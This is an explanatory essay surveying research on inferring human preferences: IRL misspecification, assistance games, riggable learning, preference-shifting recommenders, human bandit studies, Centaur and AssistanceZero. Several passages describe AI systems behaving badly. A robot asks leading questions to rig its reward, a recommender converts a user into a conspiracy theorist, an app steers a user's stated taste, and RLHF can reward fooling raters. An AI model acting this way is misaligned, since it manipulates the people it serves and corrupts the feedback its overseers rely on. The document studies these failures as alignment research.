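A robot that mistakes a literal person for a teacher has one kind of wrong model. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which studies the general problem, takes it as well known that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications, and examines which errors each model can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that a very mild error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward function.

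The exponential rule shows one way this can happen. Suppose the temperature is 0.1 and Ana goes to the worse of two places once in 1,000 lunches. The observer infers a gap in value of 0.1 × log 999 ≈ 0.69. If she went there once in a million lunches instead, the inferred gap would double to 1.38. Yet the two habits differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and no one watching her for a year would notice the difference.

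*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. The pessimistic result is that, when choices lie on a continuous scale, no required level of closeness between the model and the person's real behaviour is enough to guarantee accurate inference. For any such level, there is a possible person whose behaviour the model matches that closely but whose reward function the observer still gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest possible between any two candidate reward functions.

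Suppose a woman sets a thermostat to exactly 21.37 degrees. An observer who assumes people choose settings near the temperature they like will infer that she likes about 21.37. But she may actually like 25 and nearly always choose something close to it, except for a tiny extra probability of choosing a setting within a very narrow range around 21.37. If that range is narrow enough, 21.37 is technically her most likely exact setting, although she would hardly ever choose it. Her behaviour is almost identical to what the observer's model predicts for someone who likes 25. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that such a person is contrived, because her quirk has to occur at exactly the setting the observer happens to see.

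The optimistic result rules out quirks of this kind. It assumes that the probability of each choice varies smoothly with the reward function, in a particular sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for noodles makes bread less attractive, raising it further can't make bread more attractive again. Then

expected squared error in the reward function ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between person and model

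The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. If Ana eats noodles 88% of the time and the model predicts 95%, the divergence is about 0.038. The number c describes how strongly behaviour responds to the reward function. For this divergence and c = 1, the squared error is at most 0.075, and halving the divergence halves this limit. When choices hardly respond to the reward function, as with the person who errs at most once in 1,000 lunches, c is close to zero and the limit is too large to be useful.

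Hong and colleagues conclude that the inferred reward function will steadily improve as the model of people gets better. But their theorem guarantees only that the upper limit on the error falls. The error itself can still rise while staying below that limit, so their result and Milli and Dragan's can both be true.

Their experiments were still encouraging. They simulated people who underestimated how often a move would go wrong, people who cared too much about the near future, and demonstrators who were still learning. For the last group they used a computer game called Lunar Lander, in which the player has to land a spacecraft on a pad and the observer has to infer where the pad is. They stopped a program's training at different points and used each half-trained version as a demonstrator. The error in the inferred reward fell smoothly as the demonstrator's behaviour got closer to the finished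 version's. But each demonstrator had stopped changing by the time the observer saw it, and it lacked skill at flying, whereas Ana can walk to the bakery perfectly well but doesn't know whether she likes it.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed they were experts would infer the wrong location for the pad. The observer's error shrank as the researchers shifted its model step by step from an expert towards the real players. This improvement was easy to get because every step brought the model directly closer to how the players really behaved. The researchers had also pooled the ten players into one average player, which removed the individual differences that caused problems for Milli and Dragan's pedagogic robot.

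The type of mistake matters as well as its size. Chan, Critch and Dragan found that wrongly assuming noisy optimality did far more damage than the irrational behaviour itself. In one of their examples, a person plans at most four steps ahead on a grid with a reward at the top and another at the bottom. She heads for the bottom reward because it is the only one she can see from her starting point. An observer who assumes she plans well concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

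The observer can also be wrong about what the person could have chosen. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who has no way to judge a cheaper product on its merits and buys the one in the flashy packet. A robot that doesn't account for this will infer that she likes flashy packets. In the most extreme case, her choice is the worst, under her true reward function, of the options the robot assumes she had, and the robot's estimate moves strongly towards the opposite of what she wants. Other mistakes about her options do much less harm, so Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers who can't avoid mistakes should lean towards those.

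## What changes when the robot acts before it has learned the reward?

The robots in Milli and Dragan's test only had to identify the most likely reward function. A robot that is meant to help must also act on what it infers. A designer can have the robot infer the reward function first and optimise it afterwards, or have it act and infer together, treating what the person wants as one more unknown to account for in its plans.

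*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, a retrospective on the assistive bandit by one of its researchers, describes an ambitious version of the first design. It would apply IRL to a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then use reinforcement learning to train an AI on the resulting reward function. Assistance games follow the second design.

### Asking when the answer matters

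*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) argues for having a robot act while it is still inferring the reward. This lets the robot ask a question only when the answer affects what it should do, and avoid actions that would rule out other options until it has the answer.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the noodle bar runs out of Ana's usual dish this week. If it does, knowing her second choice is worth 0.3. Each question annoys her, which subtracts 0.05. If the app asks on Monday just in case, the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.05 = −0.02. If it waits until the dish runs out, the expected gain is 0.1 × (0.3 − 0.05) = 0.025. A robot that has to finish learning before it acts must ask all its questions before it knows which answers it will need.

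Now suppose Ana is in a meeting until noon and wants either soup or a salad, with equal probability. The right dish is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If the app orders one of them at eleven, the average reward is 0.5. If it orders the bread that goes with both and asks her at noon, she gets the dish she wants, but the delay reduces the reward from 1 to 0.9. A robot with a fixed estimate of her reward function rates both dishes at 0.5 and assigns no value to waiting, because nothing in its plan will change the estimate.

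*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) shows in simulation that a program can learn to help while finding out what to help with. The assistant and a partner who knew the goal both gained a point for each object of the right kind that either of them collected, and lost one for each of the wrong kind. When the partner also lost points for moving, the assistant brought in more of the reward than the partner did.

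The second design is harder to build. *AssistanceZero* notes that planning under uncertainty about the goal soon becomes intractable and that the robot needs an accurate model of how the person behaves.

### How many mistakes does learning take?

A robot that acts before it has finished learning will sometimes make mistakes. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) proves a limit on how often. In the paper, a robot does a series of tasks for the same person. Each task has a known reward, such as one for parking a car, and the person adds a fixed reward that the robot doesn't know, such as one for courtesy to other drivers. The robot proposes a way of doing each task. If the total reward for its proposal falls short of the best possible by more than a tolerance ε, the person shows the robot what she would have done.

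Suppose the unknown part of Ana's reward function consists of d weights between −1 and 1. The app keeps an ellipsoid, a rounded region that contains every set of weights it still considers possible, and acts as if the weights at the centre were correct. When Ana corrects an order, her choice must be better than the app's under her true weights, although the app's choice looked at least as good at the centre. Her true weights must therefore lie on one side of a cut through the centre. The app discards the other side and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the rest. The number of mistakes is at most

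2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

whatever the tasks are and whatever order they come in. This assumes that each lunch's features are scaled so that her weights add at most 1 to its value or take at most 1 away. With three weights, for hot, quick and cheap, and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is about 102 mistakes, and each one shrinks the region by at least 12%. A tolerance of 0.01 raises the limit to about 157. Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can avoid a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to d log(1/ε).

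The robot learns much faster if it can choose the tasks. The app could offer Ana a known bonus for eating at a particular place, see whether she accepts, and adjust the bonus so that each response halves the range of possible values. If each demonstration shows what she would do in every situation, seven demonstrations are enough to estimate each reward between −1 and 1 to within 0.01.

These guarantees hold only if the person already knows what she wants. If Ana has had one bad bowl of noodles and changes the app's noodle order to one from the bakery, the app may discard her true weights, and the method has no way to recover them.

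The list of features also has to be complete. Hadfield-Menell shows that a robot whose model of a person's preferences omits something she cares about can keep choosing badly with positive probability indefinitely. If Ana minds noise but the app has no weight for it, a hundred corrections about heat and price won't make its orders account for noise.

### What a question costs

Amin and colleagues count mistakes but put no price on Ana's corrections. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, charge the robot 1 point for every question. Their robot also has to learn about the world. In lunch terms, each place serves hot food with some unknown probability φ, and Ana values a hot lunch there at θ and a cold one at 1 − θ. The average reward is then

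φθ + (1 − φ)(1 − θ)

With φ = 0.9 and θ = 0.8, it is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. Each day the app can either order from a place and see whether the food is hot, or ask Ana about a place and get a noisy yes or no. The app never sees the reward.

An app that asked every fifth day would lose at least 50 points in every 250-day working year, indefinitely. Learning first and acting afterwards also fails because, however long the learning phase is, there is some chance that the robot settles on the wrong place and never looks again. In simulations with 16 places, Jeon and Van Roy let the robot try every order and every question 100 times in one version and 500 times in another. A significant number of runs in both versions still ended with the wrong choice, but the simulations covered only ten random problems.

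Thompson sampling does no better here, because it picks only actions that might be the best. Asking a question loses a point, so it is never the best action. So the robot never asks, learns nothing about Ana's preferences, and orders at random forever.

Jeon and Van Roy's solution, information-directed sampling, picks the mixture of actions with the lowest value of

(expected loss)² ÷ expected information gained

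Suppose the app has ordered from one place 500 times and never asked about it. Another order has an expected loss of 0.1 and provides about 0.001 units of information, so the ratio of squared expected loss to information is 0.01/0.001 = 10. A question carries a penalty of 1 and forgoes a lunch worth 0.7, for an expected loss of 1.7, but it provides about 0.19 units of information, so its ratio is 2.89/0.19 ≈ 15. If the app asks with a probability of 5% and otherwise orders, the ratio falls to about 3. An app that minimises this ratio therefore asks occasionally, and it asks less as the answers reduce its expected loss.

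They prove that regret under this rule grows no faster than T^(3/4) over T rounds, ignoring logarithms, so the average loss per round approaches zero. No robot in this problem can lose more than 2 points a round, but the constants are so large that with 16 places the bound doesn't improve on that limit until about a billion rounds. In simulations, regret was much lower than the bound and grew roughly as √T.

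### Asking a leading question

In Jeon and Van Roy's model, the way the robot asks a question can't affect Ana's answer. In practice, questions can be leading, and a robot that acts on the answers may have a reason to ask leading ones.

Suppose a person has one of two reward functions, which are equally likely. A robot delivers a reward of 10 if it acts on the first and the first is true, 2 if it acts on the second and the second is true, and 0 if it acts on the wrong one. If it asks an honest question, it learns which is true and delivers (10 + 2)/2 = 6 on average. Now suppose it can also ask, "You'd like the first one, wouldn't you?", and everyone says yes. If the robot is designed to take that answer as the truth, its own score is 10, but it delivers only (10 + 0)/2 = 5 on average. A robot that maximises its own score therefore asks the leading question, even though the honest one is better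 for the person.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* calls a learning process with this fault riggable. A learning process is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reward function, given everything the robot has done and seen. It is riggable if the robot can change the average reward function it expects to end up with by choosing a different policy. The process here is riggable because the honest question leads on average to half the first function plus half the second, while the leading question leads to the first alone.

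A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment and the robot's observations are only evidence about those facts. Otherwise it is influenceable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the robot cannot expect to shift its own beliefs in a chosen direction just by gathering evidence. An influenceable process may be riggable, but need not be.

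The paper illustrates the gap with chess. A coin toss decides whether a robot plays White or Black, and the robot gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to get the point if its opponent wins instead. Either way, there is a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a White win, so the process is unriggable. The robot will still make the swap, because it can lose on purpose more easily than it can win.

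There is a partial converse. If we allow a large enough set of possible environments, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after every history, and therefore the same best behaviour. But the counterpart may contain strange reward functions. For the child choosing between banking and medicine, one of them is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. So the theorem doesn't make the chess robot's behaviour any more desirable.

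Experiments on a small grid show what can go wrong when a program takes the child's place. The banker's money gave a reward of 10, the doctor's stethoscope gave 1, and each step subtracted 0.1. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct.

In one test, both parents were certain to say "doctor". Until the program asked, its learning process gave each career half the weight, so it never asked and went straight to the money. It calculated its reward as 4.9, but its actual reward was −0.1. Fetching the stethoscope would have earned it 0.9. In another test, the parents' answers were independent, which made the process unriggable but influenceable. The program asked the father because he was nearer. It calculated its reward as 5.2, but its actual reward was 2.45, compared with 5.0 for a program that walked to the mother.

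The proposed fix is to have the robot take its goal from the answer the person would have given under some fixed default policy, such as asking a neutral question. The robot can still ask a leading question, but the reply no longer counts as the truth. An assistance game gives the same protection, because the person's reward function is a hidden fact that the robot can't alter. A robot that knows everyone says yes to the leading question learns nothing from the reply, so it expects 5 from asking that question and asks the honest one instead. A robot with a wrong model of people might think the two questions are equally informative and ask the leading one by accident.

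*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* adds that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers would have to decide a lot in advance, including what counts as asking, and would be less free to correct the robot later.

A robot can easily manipulate a learner's answers, even with neutral questions. Suppose an app defines Ana's taste as whatever she says she prefers at the end of the month, and bakery orders are easier to fill. If she has one bad noodle lunch, the app only has to stop ordering noodles. Ana will honestly say "bakery" and the app will score well, even though noodles are still better under her real reward function.

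### When the robot can change what the person wants

The counterfactual repair works if there is a fixed reward function to find. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, called a dynamic reward Markov decision process, a person's reward function can change from step to step, partly in response to what the robot does. The robot influences the person if its actions change the probabilities of her reward functions over time, compared with doing nothing.

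In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates conspiracy videos at first and rates the first one −100, but once converted he rates each one +100. A recommender that maximises the sum of his ratings, each counted as he gives it, will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because −100 + 100 + 100 is positive. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

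Judging everything by the person's initial reward function doesn't solve the problem. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the robot will keep him one, even if he later changes his mind. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A robot that judges by his initial reward function pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is unhappy.

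In the earlier coffee example, which drink is better depends on whether the drinker's original or acquired taste is used to judge it. Suppose Ana rates tea at 1 and coffee at −1, but after ten days of coffee she would rate coffee at 2 and tea still at 1. Left alone, she drinks tea. Over 100 days, tea scores 100. Coffee scores 10 × (−1) + 90 × 2 = 170 if she rates each cup as she drinks it, −100 by her original taste and 200 by her acquired taste. The table applies Carroll and colleagues' eight objectives to this choice and gives a weakness they find in each.

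| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Drink | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hers at each moment | Coffee | Rewards changing people |
| Final | Hers at the end | Coffee | Ignores earlier objections |
| Initial | Hers at the start | Tea | Can lock in old tastes |
| Natural shifts | Hers as it would have developed without the robot | Tea | Can't aim to improve on that development |
| Constrained real-time | Hers at each moment, with no influence allowed | Tea | May permit almost nothing |
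| Myopic | Hers now, one step ahead | Tea | Less capable, and can still influence her |
| Privileged | One reward function chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguously desirable | All her possible selves | Tea | Often permits only inaction |

Under the last objective, the robot may change a person only if each of her possible reward functions rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that meet this condition, the robot picks one that can't be improved for one reward function without making things worse for another. The coffee policy doesn't meet the condition because Ana's tea-loving reward function rates it 200 lower than doing nothing.

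A shorter planning horizon may remove the reason to influence someone. With real-time ratings, coffee scores higher than tea only over periods longer than 30 days, so an app that plans a week ahead would not influence Ana. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in a simple class of problems, a robot with a long enough horizon will change a person if her average reward after the change would be higher than any she could have without it. But a recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, since the damage to the user's trust comes later.

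All these examples are invented and very small. They prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often real systems change people in these ways. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designer knows how preferences change, which makes the problem easier than it would be in practice.

The learning rules in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* can handle preferences that change between rounds, but the paper proves fundamental limits on learning how to assist in the adaptive setting, where preferences can respond to earlier play.

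### Help or steering?

If Ana's tastes are fixed, an app that orders noodles again after one bad bowl is helping her. She learns more about her existing reward function, and she can judge the experiment by it. The exploring robot in the assistive bandit relies on the person's reward function being fixed in this way.

But Carroll and colleagues count beliefs as part of the state that determines a person's evaluations, so in their model even this robot influences Ana. Their strictest objective would forbid this influence because it requires the approval of every possible self. While disappointed, Ana rates noodles at 0 and the bakery at 0.5, so she considers every scheduled noodle lunch half a point worse than the bakery. The objective would therefore leave her at the bakery for good.

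Others would let the later self decide, because people's judgements generally improve with experience, but a successfully manipulated person would approve too. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman, Alice, who asks her assistant to keep her off unhealthy food. An assistant that maximises her eventual satisfaction might instead soothe her worries about health, leaving her content with fast food. Always following her original request isn't obviously right either, since she may later change her mind for good reasons. People also sometimes want a system to influence them, as with a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

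The robot in *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) doesn't infer a goal, so it doesn't have to choose between a person's selves. Instead, it tries to increase her empowerment, which is her ability to control what happens around her. In the paper's example, a robot can open four doors for someone. Door A is too small for her, and D leads to the same place as C, so the robot opens B and C and lets her choose. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the approach to larger problems, including the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. The approach suits a person who knows where she wants to go, but it does less for Ana, who could have walked into the noodle bar any day and stayed out because she wrongly thought she wouldn't like it.

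We can't tell from the mathematics alone whether the influence is welcome or manipulative. If we replace the coffee with conspiracy videos and keep all the numbers the same, the acquired taste looks like manipulation. Carroll and colleagues note that the influence in their own examples can seem welcome if the story changes but the structure stays the same.

The robot's reason for offering the new option is a better test of whether it is steering the person. An app that orders noodles because it doesn't know whether Ana likes them can work with either result. A recommender that shows Bob conspiracy videos because converts give higher ratings succeeds only if he is converted, much like the robot with the leading question. By this test, though, the app that serves coffee because Ana will come to love it is also steering her, and many people would be grateful for that.

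The app could ask her beforehand whether she would like to acquire the taste. Carroll and colleagues' model cannot directly represent her answer, because its reward functions rate what happens to a person but not the change from one reward function to another. They suggest adding preferences about such changes.

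## Do the models fit real people and present-day AI systems?

Most of the learners so far were programs that followed rules researchers had chosen. A robot trained on those rules can help Ana only if she learns in a similar way. Psychologists study how people learn in these situations by having them play bandit games for points or money.

### How people play bandits

Steyvers, Lee and Wagenmakers (2008), in *A Bayesian analysis of human decision-making on bandit problems*, had 451 people at the University of Amsterdam play 20 bandits each. Every bandit had four arms and lasted 15 rounds. The screen showed how often each arm had paid out and how often it had failed, so nobody had to remember. The researchers then checked which of four rules best described each person:

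- guessing at random;
- win-stay-lose-shift;
- choosing the arm with the best record so far;
- planning optimally, given some assumption about how generous the arms are.

All the rules except guessing allowed for occasional slips. Win-stay-lose-shift fitted about half of the participants best, even though it ignores everything on the screen except the last result. Most of the rest were split fairly evenly between the best-record rule and optimal planning, and very few guessed. Even the optimal planners differed widely in how often they seemed to expect the arms to give a reward.

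In the assistive bandit, a robot can work out how every lunch went if the person follows win-stay-lose-shift. The comparison gives only limited support for assuming that people do, because it shows only which of four rules came closest for each person. Zhang and Yu, in *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*, analysed the same games round by round with a different set of rules, and win-stay-lose-shift did worse than several of them. People sometimes left an arm that had just given a reward, and they became less likely to leave after a loss as the end of the game approached. An app therefore can't treat every switch as a sign of a bad lunch.

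The rule that fitted best in Zhang and Yu's analysis describes a forgetful learner who looks a short way ahead. She chooses as if the next round were her last chance to explore, and as if each arm's success rate might change at any time, on average about every five rounds, although the experimenters had told participants that the rates were fixed. An ε-greedy learner with the same forgetfulness fitted almost as well when Zhang and Yu fitted the rules to each person separately, and it described the early rounds better. Steyvers and colleagues did not include a forgetful rule in their comparison. Because forgetful learners react mostly to recent results, the study may have counted some of them as win-stay-lose-shift players.

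Forgetting can help a learner recover from early bad luck. Suppose Ana expects 60% of noodle lunches to be good, and one bad bowl lowers her estimate to 40%. She is sure that half of her bakery lunches are good. If she forgets at the rate that Zhang and Yu estimated, the effect of the bad bowl shrinks by 19% a day, and her noodle estimate rises from 40% to 44%, 47%, 49% and then 51%. She eats at the bakery for three days and then returns to the noodle bar, whereas a greedy Ana with a perfect memory would never return.

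But she also forgets the good bowls, so her estimates never settle. Chan and colleagues' proof that a robot can help by exploring for a person doesn't cover learners like her, because it assumes that the person's averages approach the true rewards.

### Two kinds of exploration

The horizon task, which Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2014, tests whether people explore on purpose. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* describes a version in which a player chooses between two slot machines with different average payouts. The computer dictates the first four choices, either one from one machine and three from the other, or two from each. The player then makes her own choices, sometimes only one and sometimes several.

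Information is useful only if she has choices left in which to use it. If she picks the less familiar machine more often with several choices left than with one, she is exploring deliberately, which psychologists call directed exploration. When she has seen both machines equally often, she may also pick the one with the lower average more often with several choices left, which is called random exploration. According to *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, people appear to make their choices more random when randomness is more useful. The two kinds of exploration may also rely on different brain processes. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* used magnetic stimulation and concluded that this region is involved in directed but not random exploration.

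An observer who assumes a fixed amount of noise will misread people who explore this way. Suppose Ana picks the bakery 30% of the time when she expects to stay in town for months and 12% of the time in her last week. An observer who assumes a temperature of 0.1 throughout would infer that noodles are better by 0.08 in the first period and by 0.20 in the second. Her tastes haven't changed, but she explores less in her last week because she has less use for information when she is about to leave.

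### Can a robot measure how someone explores?

If people explore differently, a robot could try to measure how each person explores. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, tested how well this works. They gave 236 people three bandit tasks, including the horizon task, and retested 175 of them six weeks later. They fitted a standard model to each person's choices and checked whether the people who explored most the first time also explored most the second time. A score of 1 would mean that the differences between people had not changed.

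In the horizon task, the two exploration measures scored only 0.11 and 0.30. In the other two tasks, they scored between 0.47 and 0.51. A much simpler measure, how often a person switched arms, was more stable, with scores from 0.56 to 0.69.

The measures also agreed poorly between tasks. Directed exploration in the horizon task correlated only 0.12 and 0.17 with directed exploration in the other two tasks. In the task where all the payouts kept drifting, people on average avoided uncertain arms instead of seeking them out. Part of the problem is that each score in the horizon task is a difference between two conditions, and such differences are known to be noisy. With simpler models, Witte and colleagues found two kinds of exploration that carried over between tasks, but both were closely related to working memory and neither matched how exploratory people said they were.

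A robot that learns how Ana chooses lunch therefore can't assume that she will choose films or furniture in the same way.

All of these experiments also leave out the unusual part of Ana's case, which is that she has to find out what she enjoys. The participants already knew that they wanted points and had to find out which arms gave them. Ana might use the same rule to learn both kinds of thing, but a bandit task that rewards people with points can't test whether she does.

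### A language model trained on human choices

Researchers can train a program on a large record of what people did instead of choosing a rule by hand. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) did this in *Centaur* with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model made by Meta. They turned 160 psychology experiments, including many bandit tasks, into text covering about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. They then trained the model to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done and seen so far. The published version is titled *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

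Binz and colleagues kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur gave these people's choices an average probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. These averages are geometric means, calculated from the paper's average log-likelihoods. Centaur's training data contained no three-armed bandits, but it still gave people's choices on one a probability of about 66%. The specialised model gave them 38%, little better than random guessing.

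The comparison puts the specialised models at a disadvantage because Binz and colleagues gave each model a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to each person. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, but their main objection is that a program can predict a person's next choice well without behaving like a person when it runs on its own.

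They illustrate this with a program that usually repeats the last choice. People often repeat their choices, so the program predicts most of them correctly. But when it plays by itself, it stays with the same arm even after that arm has stopped giving rewards.

Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play a bandit task by itself. One arm gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur reacted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never changed arms. Llama without the extra training was worse at predicting choices in this task but adapted more clearly. The test used a simple learning rule as its benchmark rather than real people, so it shows that Centaur responded weakly to reward but doesn't directly measure how much its behaviour differs from that of humans.

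Namazova and colleagues had data from 31 people for the horizon task. When Centaur played by itself, it didn't show the difference between short and long games that the task was designed to detect. Binz and colleagues had reported the opposite, that Centaur explored about as deliberately as people do. Part of the disagreement may come from the two groups measuring different things. Binz and colleagues fitted a model to Centaur's choices and compared the size of its bonus for information with people's, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often Centaur chose the better machine.

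*Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and programs approached three other tasks, including a gambling game with four decks of cards. The researchers measured habits such as repeating a choice after a win and exploring early. On average, Centaur differed from people by 0.44 standard deviations on these measures, while three general-purpose models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) differed by 1.07 to 1.65. A program trained to tell people from machines classified Centaur as a person in 44% of runs and each of the other three models as a person in at most 20%. Three of the four researchers work for Proof of Human, a company with an interest in telling people from machines, and two had also worked on Centaur.

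### Could such a model help to infer rewards?

An observer in the inverse bandit needs a model of how Ana responds to good and bad lunches. Centaur predicts people's choices from their earlier choices and results, so it could replace a hand-written learning rule.

This works only if Centaur's predictions depend on the rewards in the right way. Suppose half of Ana's lunches are good, and she goes back to the same place after 95% of good lunches and 85% of bad ones. A model that uses these two rates gives her choices an average probability of 73%. A model that always predicts a return with probability 90% scores 72%, which is almost as good. But when Ana switches, the first model gives odds of 3 to 1 that her last lunch was bad, while the second gives even odds. As with Milli and Dragan's models of teachers, good predictions don't guarantee good inferences, and Namazova and colleagues' test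 gives some reason to worry that Centaur's predictions depend too little on rewards.

A designer could also use Centaur as a practice partner for a robot, as Chan and colleagues used their simulated learners. Centaur would then need to behave realistically over many rounds, including in response to the robot's choices, which is where Namazova and colleagues found it weakest. A robot that practised with a partner that never changes arms would learn that offering anything new is pointless.

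Other researchers already use Centaur to stand in for people. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories using experiments in which Centaur supplied 25 artificial participants at a time. The researchers tested the theories on ten experiments with real people and concluded that such theories can generalise to humans. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical objections to treating Centaur's success as a sign that it works the way human minds do. An observer doesn't need Centaur to work that way as long as its predictions are accurate, but the similarity matters more when a robot puts people in situations that the training data didn't cover.

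### What AI developers do instead

Developers of AI assistants mostly infer what people want in a cruder way, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. The developers train a reward model, a program that gives each response a number, to match these choices, and then train the assistant to produce responses with high numbers. The usual formula is

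P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the number that the reward model gives. This is the exponential rule with two options and a temperature of 1, so it assumes that the rater already knows what she prefers and treats her first comparison in the same way as her thousandth.

Suppose a new rater compares a confident answer with a careful one 1,000 times. For the first 500 comparisons, she picks the confident answer 60% of the time. Then she starts checking the facts and picks it only 20% of the time. Overall she has picked it 40% of the time, so a reward model trained on all 1,000 choices rates the careful answer higher by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Training on only her later choices would give a gap of log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39.

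Giving more weight to later comparisons would help if the rater had learned something, but would hurt if she had only become tired or careless. The drop in reversals in Delaney and colleagues' experiment suggests that early comparisons may be less reliable, but participants there were discovering the value of a fictional fruit, which is quite different from judging an essay.

RLHF also gives an assistant little reason to find out what someone wants. *AssistanceZero* explains that raters usually compare conversations that differ only in the assistant's last message. An assistant trained to make that message look good gains little by asking a question whose answer would improve the rest of the conversation. An assistant can also fool raters into approving of unhelpful responses, in which case the training rewards deception.

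### Chan looks back

Lawrence Chan, first author on the assistive bandit paper, reviewed it in 2026, seven years after it appeared. The project began in 2017, when Dylan Hadfield-Menell suggested it to Chan, then an intern at Berkeley. It seemed strange to them that assistance games assumed people know their own reward function. Someone who has never eaten durian, for example, can't easily tell whether she will like it. Chan also had more serious examples in mind, such as a person who can't tell whether a course of action is right until she has thought about it longer.

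Chan still believes in the core idea, and he considers the paper's main result to be the proof that a robot that ignores a person's learning can stop her from finding out what she wants. He is less impressed by the finding that a person who informs the robot can do better than one who chooses well alone. The paper called this surprising, but he now thinks it was fairly obvious.

Chan's main criticism is that the setting may be too simple to be interesting. The first version of the paper covered a wider range of tasks, but a conference rejected it, partly because the reviewers couldn't see what followed from the framework. Chan and his colleagues then narrowed it to bandits, which got the paper published but, he thinks, removed much of what had made the idea interesting. A bandit has no environment that changes with the person's actions, and the simulated people followed unrealistic rules.

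The paper also didn't show how to use its insight in a real system. The researchers trained neural networks to help each kind of simulated person, which avoided the question of how a robot should represent someone else's learning. Chan writes that the paper would have been much stronger with less theory and a simple application to real human data, even in a toy setting. The experiments on human bandit players suggest that real data would have been a demanding test, since people don't follow any single one of the paper's five rules.

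Chan says that almost nobody in AI safety has built on the work, and that its main effect was on his own career. Koller and colleagues extended the model to biased people in 2021, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues returned to the problem of inferring a learner's preferences in 2026, but neither started a large line of research. Chan thinks this is because assistance games in general proved too hard to apply to large models and complicated tasks. By 2022, the standard method was to train a reward model on human preferences. That method doesn't involve a person acting alongside the AI, or account for people's uncertainty about what they want. Chan also thinks the theory itself was not very fruitful.

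### Assistance games on a larger scale

*AssistanceZero* is evidence against the first part of that explanation. It shows that a robot can learn to play a much larger assistance game than earlier ones and be useful to real people. In the game, a person builds a house out of blocks in a version of Minecraft, and an assistant helps without having seen the plan. The pair gains a point for each correct change and loses one for each wrong change.

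A standard training method failed at this. The assistant was often wrong about the house at first, so it mostly learned that placing blocks loses points and ended up doing almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next actions, and the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves.

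The researchers also needed a simulated person for the assistant to practise with. They recorded five people building houses and compared several programs with the recordings.

| Builder | Error in predicting people's moves (cross entropy) | Share of house finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | – | 80% |
| Trained to maximise reward, with some randomness | 12.23 | 99% |
| Trained to imitate people | 1.89 | 41% |
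| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |

The program trained to maximise reward, which roughly models a noisily optimal person, was by far the worst at predicting what people did. The pure imitator predicted best, but when it worked alone it built only about half as much as real people because its small errors accumulated. Namazova and colleagues found the same gap in Centaur between predicting people's behaviour and reproducing it. Adding planning made the predictions slightly worse but brought the building pace much closer to people's, so the researchers used this version to train the final assistant.

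With AssistanceZero's help, the simulated person needed 179 building moves instead of 245 and finished slightly more of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper saved only about four moves. Real participants also needed significantly fewer moves with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the person removed one block, it would remove the other extra blocks.

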